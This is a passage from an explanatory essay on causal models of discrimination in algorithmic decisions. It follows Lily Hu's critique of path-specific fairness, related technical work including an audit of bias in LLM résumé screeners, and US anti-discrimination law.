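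The only policy that satisfies this requirement is to admit every applicant with the same probability. Suppose the highest chance of admission any applicant has is p. If the race of the applicants with that chance were different along the unfair path, they would have a range of scores, and their average chance across those scores would also have to be p. Since nobody's chance is higher than p, the average can equal p only if the chance is p at every one of those scores. So everyone in the other racial group has a chance of p, and the same argument starting from that group shows that everyone in the first group does too. If the college also knows applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it may select by age but still not by score.

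In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found policies that produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the path-specific policy did. They also prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, there is an alternative to the path-specific policy that everyone who values graduation would prefer, whether they are neutral about diversity or care about it a great deal.

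The college doesn't need a lottery if race shifts every score by the same amount, because it can comply by setting two cut-offs that far apart. This is the case in Hu's example, where adding 0.2 to the GPAs of Black students at Pomona is the same as giving them a cut-off of 3.65 when white students have 3.85. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. An employer who set separate cut-offs by race would also face a legal obstacle, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them on employment-related tests. The proof that a lottery is needed also doesn't cover versions of the definition that compare broader groups of applicants, although the policies that satisfy those versions are usually still worse than some alternative.

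Presumably nobody who labeled the test-score path unfair wanted a lottery, so they learned something by working through the model, contrary to the circularity argument. But most people who see the result will give up the label or the definition rather than accept the lottery, as Hu would predict. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest choosing policies by their expected consequences. This still requires causal reasoning, but about the effects of decisions rather than the effects of race. Their standard won't persuade everyone, because someone who thinks a biased test wrongs each applicant it holds back may not care that another policy yields more graduates.

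### A shrinking direct effect

It might seem that we could avoid all this by returning to the direct effect, which doesn't require anyone to label paths. Hu argues in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) that the same problem arises there. Suppose that Black workers earn less partly because they are concentrated in badly paid parts of the labor market. One researcher draws a single arrow,

race → wages

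and treats the divided labor market as part of how that arrow works. Another researcher adds a point for it,

race → position in the labor market → wages

and keeps a separate arrow from race to wages for everything else. Say that the racial gap in wages is $6,000 a year and that the divided labor market accounts for $4,000 of it (the figures are invented). The direct effect is $6,000 in the simple diagram and $2,000 in the other. The researchers agree on every fact about wages, but if the direct effect measures discrimination, they disagree about how much there is. By adding more points, for neighborhood or family wealth, a researcher can make the direct effect vanish.

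Statisticians know that adding variables to a model can shrink an effect, but Hu says we need a reason to stop at a particular set of variables. No set of controls guarantees that the only thing left is racial animus, meaning dislike of a racial group, though that would be a natural place to stop. Hu argues that we suspect animus behind the remaining gap only because of what we already know about race.

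Asking about a particular decision-maker helps. An employer setting the pay for one job didn't create the labor market, so we can ask whether this employer would have paid an otherwise similar white worker more. This helps less when a point added to the causal diagram is part of the decision itself. Hu criticizes a 2018 National Academies report on policing that warns against inferring bias from stops alone, because Black and white pedestrians might have behaved differently, some nervously and others calmly. If officers find the same behavior more suspicious in a Black pedestrian, a diagram with a separate point for "suspicious behavior" leaves some of the officers' bias out of the direct effect.

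Hu's last objection is to modularity, the assumption that we can change one causal link and leave the others as they are. Researchers sometimes estimate how much of the racial gap in police killings would remain if Black and white people had the same incomes. Hu asks why we should expect race to affect policing the same way in such a society, or why being Black would be the same thing there. This is a serious problem when researchers imagine away a large inequality, but less of one in Jamal's case, because an employer who adds 0.2 to his GPA leaves the rest of society as it was.

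### Who chooses the paths

In *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML ...*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) quotes the passage about the three Gregs and concludes that experts would have to agree on which paths are fair, and on which populations to use when estimating the effects along the unfair ones. This conclusion is milder than Hu's, because the circularity argument would apply even if the experts agreed.

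Researchers who build these methods mostly accept that someone else has to make the choice. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, divide the gap between two groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect and a "spurious" part, which comes from factors that are associated with race but aren't effects of it. They describe a spectrum from disparate treatment, which they interpret as a ban on direct effects, to an extreme form of disparate impact, which allows race no effect at all. Business necessity determines where a case falls between them, and the method's user decides what counts as necessary. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) builds this into an algorithm that requires the user to classify each of the three parts. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the user chooses among three labels, because business necessity can be weak or strong.

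Plečko and Bareinboim also have a good answer to Hu's question about what causal reasoning adds. They prove that, in randomly drawn linear models, forcing the gap between groups to zero almost never removes the direct, indirect and spurious effects, because these can cancel out. An employer might mark women down but still hire men and women at the same rate because the women who applied were better qualified, and someone who looked only at the hiring rates would miss the marking down.

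Yu, Park and Moon (2026) also found cancellation in *PopResume*, an audit of AI résumé screeners. They had language models, some of which could also read images, score 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They labeled the effects of race and gender through education and experience "business necessity" and those through name and address "redlining." In 6 of 120 tests, direct and indirect effects largely cancelled, so the overall effect was close to zero. In 53 tests, both the business-necessity and redlining paths had an effect.

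The labels in this audit are open to Hu's objections. Treating all influence through education as a business necessity would give Jamal the counterpart with a 3.7 GPA, however hostile his school was. It also assumes a necessity that an employer would have to prove in court, and that the employer in *Griggs* failed to prove for a diploma requirement. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests whose résumés didn't state race or gender, which they attribute to the models inferring the missing attribute from details such as names. But then the influence passes through the name, and another analyst could reasonably call it redlining. Yu and colleagues accept that other groupings are possible and that the fairness of a path is a normative question.

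Sometimes the mathematics also restricts the choice. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) let a user decide which effects of sex to remove when a language model writes profiles of job applicants. The user might permit the influence of sex on salary through education but not its direct influence. To be sure of estimating the permitted effects correctly without stronger assumptions, a user who permits a feature must also permit any earlier feature that sex affects and that directly influences the permitted one. So someone who wanted to permit the path through employment might also have to permit the path through education, whether or not they thought it fair.

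Analysts may not even agree on which paths exist. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three causal discovery procedures to the same census-based income data. Some paths relevant to fairness appeared under one procedure and were missing or unresolved under another. Better data might settle some of these disagreements, but not whether education is a legitimate qualification or a stand-in for accumulated disadvantage. Zanna and colleagues want analysts to publish a "Causal Card" with each fairness claim, listing the claim's assumptions, what it leaves out and whether it holds up under other models. The card would be most useful where the organization that chose the labels is also the one whose decisions are in question. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as allowing institutions to decide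 which paths are admissible. An employer that made that decision could clear itself by permitting the path that caused the gap.

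## What Hu proposes instead, in 2019 and since

### Starting from just outcomes

Hu's proposal takes up only the last few paragraphs of the second Phenomenal World essay. Hu writes that anyone who wants to build a racially just decision procedure should first ask what results a just one would produce. The answer may be definite enough to aim for, though it probably won't be an exact racial breakdown. Causal diagrams are secondary, because our judgments about outcomes shape the diagrams, "not the other way around." An employer would decide roughly what share of callbacks should go to Black applicants and look for a procedure that comes close to it, without having to work out what Jamal's GPA would have been if he were white.

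Hu calls the larger aim "a more substantive relational equality" but doesn't explain the term. Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think equality is mainly about how people stand toward one another. They object when some people can dominate others or when a society treats a group as inferior, and they care about who gets which jobs largely because it affects those relations. On this view, a racial gap in hiring is unjust if it helps keep Black people in a subordinate position. This makes a target harder to set, because two companies could hire the same share of Black applicants while only one ever promoted Black employees to positions of authority. Hu doesn't explain how to derive a callback rate from relational equality.

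Hu offers two examples in which the causal question is supposed to matter little. One is the large health gap between Black and white Americans. Hu says that the health Black people "would have had" in some counterfactual scenario is irrelevant to whether the gap is unjust and to what can be done about it. The first claim is plausible if a rich society owes everyone decent health, whatever made them ill. But it doesn't hold for every gap. White Americans get melanoma far more often than Black Americans, and hardly anyone considers this unjust, because the main reason is that lighter skin gives less protection from the sun. The second claim is wrong as it stands, since nobody can close a gap without knowing what would change it. Hu could fairly reply that this requires knowing the effects of clinics or clean air, not the effects of race, but learning those effects still takes a lot of causal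 inference.

The other example is Stuyvesant High School, a selective public school in New York City that admits students by a single test. In 2019 it offered places to 895 students, seven of them Black. Hu thinks that if we decide what elite public schools are for, and how much some racial balance in them matters, we will know "rather quickly" whether that number is evidence of an unfair process. But some of the dispute is causal. If the gap arises mostly in elementary schools, the seven offers are evidence of unfairness there, and the city might want to change the admissions rule without thinking that the test had treated anyone unfairly. Most of the offers went to Asian American students, so comparing Jamals with Gregs also isn't enough to decide what balance would be just.

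The essay ends with a play on a line by Chief Justice John Roberts. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), Roberts wrote that the way to end racial discrimination is to "stop discriminating on the basis of race," meaning that schools should not consider race even to integrate. Hu imagines Roberts's "racially just counterpart" saying instead that we should "fix inequalities in the category of race." Both lines sound circular, but Roberts's rules out considering race whatever the result, while Hu's sets a goal and leaves open how to reach it.

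### Setting the target

Hu's opening question also contains a counterfactual, because the outcome of a just procedure depends on who applies. Suppose that 10 percent of a city's qualified applicants are Black today, but 20 percent would be if its schools were equally good. If callbacks follow qualifications, a just procedure would give Black applicants about 10 percent of callbacks in the actual city and 20 percent in the city with equal schools. To choose between these targets, we have to decide how much an employer should make up for unequal schools, which is much the same choice as the one between Greg and Greg1. An advantage of starting from outcomes is that more people can argue about a share of callbacks than about a path in a diagram. But Hu doesn't say in the essays who should set the target or what to do when people disagree about it.

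Hu does not reject causal thinking altogether. In the second essay, she describes path-specific methods as a significant advance and says drawing a causal diagram might help public debate. She also leaves open whether some ideal relation between counterparts could eventually capture the kind of equality we want.

Hu goes further in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, a post written after the 2020 protests. Researchers had been arguing about whether police records can be used to estimate the effect of race on police violence. If officers stop Black people for more minor reasons than white people, the recorded stops of the two groups are not alike. One camp concluded that this biases the estimates, and the other answered that a second bias might cancel out the first. Hu argues that the data can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how policing works. Similarly, two sentencing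 experts may disagree about whether to compare only people with the same history of parole violations because they disagree about whether race has already affected that history.

Hu nevertheless urges critics of racial injustice to take part in these disputes. The protesters made empirical claims about the police as well as moral ones, and Hu doesn't want to leave the authority of statistics to their opponents. Hu thinks statistical methods cannot supply new norms but can add detail to our picture of the society we are judging.

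### Blame, individual claims and the law

Two employers might call back equally few Black applicants, one because it throws away résumés with Black-sounding names and the other because no bus runs to the site and few Black candidates apply. Only the first has treated anyone worse because of race. An anonymous commenter on Jessica Hullman's post makes the related point that Pearl is asking about the employer's intent and Hu about disparity. Hu's text has a reasonable answer for people who design hiring systems, since they need to know which system to use, not whom to blame. It has none for someone who wants to accuse an employer of discrimination, because the accuser has to say what the employer did.

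A similar difficulty is that a company could meet any target for Black applicants as a group and still reject Jamal because he is Black. The Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often than white candidates, but in the end it promoted about 23 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The Court let Black candidates who had failed the test sue because Title VII protects individuals, and a good result for the group was no defense.

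Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that Title VII doesn't always require a plaintiff like Jamal to show that the employer would have called him back if he were white. He can also win by showing that race was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors motivated it too. This counts against Pearl's reading of the law, but it doesn't help the outcome-first proposal, because what motivated a particular employer is still a causal question, and setting a target can't settle it.

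American law also restricts what anyone can do to reach a target. In *Parents Involved*, the Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used race in assigning some students, to keep each school's racial mix close to its district's. In 2023 it ruled against the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. For ten years in a row, Black students had made up between 10.0 and 11.7 percent of those Harvard admitted, and Roberts took this as a sign of racial balancing.

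Employers face limits as well. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after learning that no Black candidate would be promoted, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Court held that this was disparate treatment. To discard the results lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. The ruling limits what Hu recommends, which is roughly to change a procedure because its racial results look wrong.

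Hu can answer part of this objection. The essay is about justice rather than legal compliance, and Hu notes that fairness researchers already look beyond the injustices the law recognizes. The law also leaves some room for racial goals. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided *Parents Involved*, wrote that districts could pursue integration by choosing where to build new schools or how to draw attendance zones, as long as they didn't sort individual students by race. But courts have mostly allowed racial classifications only as a remedy for specific past discrimination. Anyone who relies on that exception has to show what caused the imbalance, so courts may start with the causal question that Hu wanted to put second.

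### Drawing what a category consists of

The 2020 paper also contains a more technical proposal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley admissions case as two equations:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

S is the applicant's sex, D the department and A the admission decision. The function f describes how applicants of each sex choose departments, and g describes how the university responds to an applicant's sex and department. We can define a direct effect in two ways. We could have everybody apply to the math department, and compare the results when every form is marked "male" and when every form is marked "female." Or we could let applicants choose their own departments and change only the sex on the form. Both definitions rely on modularity, so changing f must leave g unchanged.

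Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this works for sex, because math is "a male-y thing." More men than women apply to study it, and people associate it with men. If women began to apply as often as men, f would change. According to the model, g would not, so a committee would respond to a woman who applied in math as it does now. But it may respond that way partly because such women are unusual. In that case g would change too, and so would part of what it means to be a woman in that society.

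They explain the mistake with a comparison to religion. If we draw being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass, modularity implies that every Catholic could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead and "Catholic" would still mean what it means today. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but the religion consists partly of such practices, so it can't exist first and then cause them.

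The same reasoning explains why only some categories matter morally. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but we wouldn't normally worry about those people's social standing. If society steered them away from math and toward the humanities, however, having attached earlobes would come to mean more than having a certain kind of ear, and rejecting people for it would start to look like discrimination.

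Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want researchers to draw constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. We could then ask how the meaning of a group would change if one of those parts changed, and debate which ways of acting on the category are wrong. They give no method for deciding which features are parts of a category. They also acknowledge in a footnote that we would still need a moral theory of fair treatment, so the diagram, like a causal one, would not settle which actions are wrong.

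As with Jamal's GPA, the modularity objection is weaker when the imagined change is small. Changing only the sex marked on existing forms would not change how male math is.

### Race as a summary of other features

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues accept that social practices constitute categories such as gender and race, but argue that causal models can still represent these categories. They think the trouble comes from putting a category and its parts in the same diagram, so they use two models, one for the category and another for the features that make it up. Their main example is gender, and they say the approach works equally well for race.

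They introduce it with a bird trained to peck at red things. In a detailed model, the exact shade of an object, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise, causes the bird to peck or not. In a simpler model, the cause is the object's color, red or blue. A rule called an *alignment* translates the detailed model into the simpler one by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. There is no causal arrow from red to crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red.

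The simple model is a good summary if the alignment is *causally consistent*:

τ(P_low(I)) = P_high(τ(I))

Here, I is a change to the detailed model, such as turning a crimson object cyan, and P_low(I) is the result in that model. The alignment is τ, and P_high is the result in the simple model. The equation requires that we get the same answer whether we make the change and then translate the result, or translate the change and then make it. It holds for this bird because turning crimson into cyan stops the pecking, and so does turning red into blue. If the bird pecked only at crimson, the equation would fail, because turning a blue object red would lead to pecking for one shade of red and not for another.

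For gender, the detailed model contains features such as a person's name, pronouns, clothes and education, and the alignment states which combinations of them amount to being a man or a woman. Modularity now has to hold only within each model. Because the two résumés in an audit study have different names, most people who could have sent the first are of one gender and most who could have sent the second are of another. With consistent alignments,

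P(callback | do(Gen₁)) − P(callback | do(Gen₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where "do" means that we set the feature ourselves. The experiment then measures an effect of gender itself, and not merely of names or perceptions. Mossé and colleagues think this is an advantage over Weinberger's account, which they say would have to treat names, clothes and much else as mere signals of gender until nothing was left for gender to consist of.

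Consistency is a strong requirement, however. Changing an applicant's university from Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia would usually change the gender that a résumé suggests, just as changing the name Anne to Andrew would. Suppose, hypothetically, that the new name raises the callback rate by three percentage points and the new university raises it by one. Then gender has no single effect on callbacks, and we have to decide which change is relevant. Mossé and colleagues agree that this is a normative decision and leave it to others. They argue that the need for such a decision is not an objection to causal models as such, because a causal model lets people state exactly what they disagree about.

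This is a good answer to the claim that causal models can't represent socially constructed categories. It is a much weaker objection to the 2019 essays, because choosing between Anne's name and Anne's college is very like choosing among the three Gregs. It may even create a difficulty for path-specific methods. If unequal schooling is part of what race is, it can't appear alongside race in the simpler model, so that model has no path from race through schooling to label as fair or unfair.

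### Algorithms that act on race

Hu has since applied the constitutive view to algorithms that never receive a person's race. For example, a lender's system may use zip codes, which correlate with race. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024), Hu argues that methods for separating the causal effects of race cannot tell us whether such a system decides on the basis of race. Hu instead proposes a "thick constructivist" account, which Hu had presented in a 2022 talk with the same title as the paper. On this account, to have a race is to occupy a social position because of certain physical traits, and a set of statistical regularities shows what that position is. Someone who acts on the correlations that constitute the position is acting on the basis of race. If residential segregation is one of those correlations, the lender's system acts on the basis of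 race when it uses zip codes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The account needs a limit on which correlations constitute race. Income, education, health and many other things correlate with race in the United States, and if all of these correlations constitute race, almost any lending rule acts on it. Such rules would not necessarily all be wrong, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann said in 2020 that acting on a category is not always wrongful discrimination. They also said that their view undermines the usual grounds for distinguishing disparate treatment from disparate impact.

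Hu's argument could backfire in American courts. If using zip codes is acting on race, a school district that draws its attendance zones to integrate its schools is arguably acting on race too. An opponent could try to use the argument against the measures Kennedy wanted to permit.

More recently, Hu has turned to whether social scientists can study the effects of race at all. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) describes a tension. A cause is supposed to make a difference when other things are equal, but social inequalities define race, so making other things equal removes some of what the researchers wanted to study. Hu hopes to resolve this "without giving up on the scientific project of causal inquiry about race." Hu (2025) had stated the same aim in almost the same words in *How Race Makes a Difference*.

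This is consistent with the 2019 essays, in which Hu argued that we can't define discrimination by finding effects of race, without denying that race has effects. Someone can hold that view and still study those effects. The aim is harder to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which rejected any method that treats a category like sex as one modular cause among others. By 2024, however, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann were saying that empirical tests of discrimination can work if researchers state their views about race and fairness.

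Hu's position on discrimination itself has become stronger since 2019, when Hu claimed only that moral judgments shape the causal diagrams we draw. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a 2025 article argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused a decision beg the question. In the abstract of another article, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu argues that for categories such as race and sex, the causal order itself depends on "the moral and political." If this is right, even a perfect diagram could not be a morally neutral test of discrimination.
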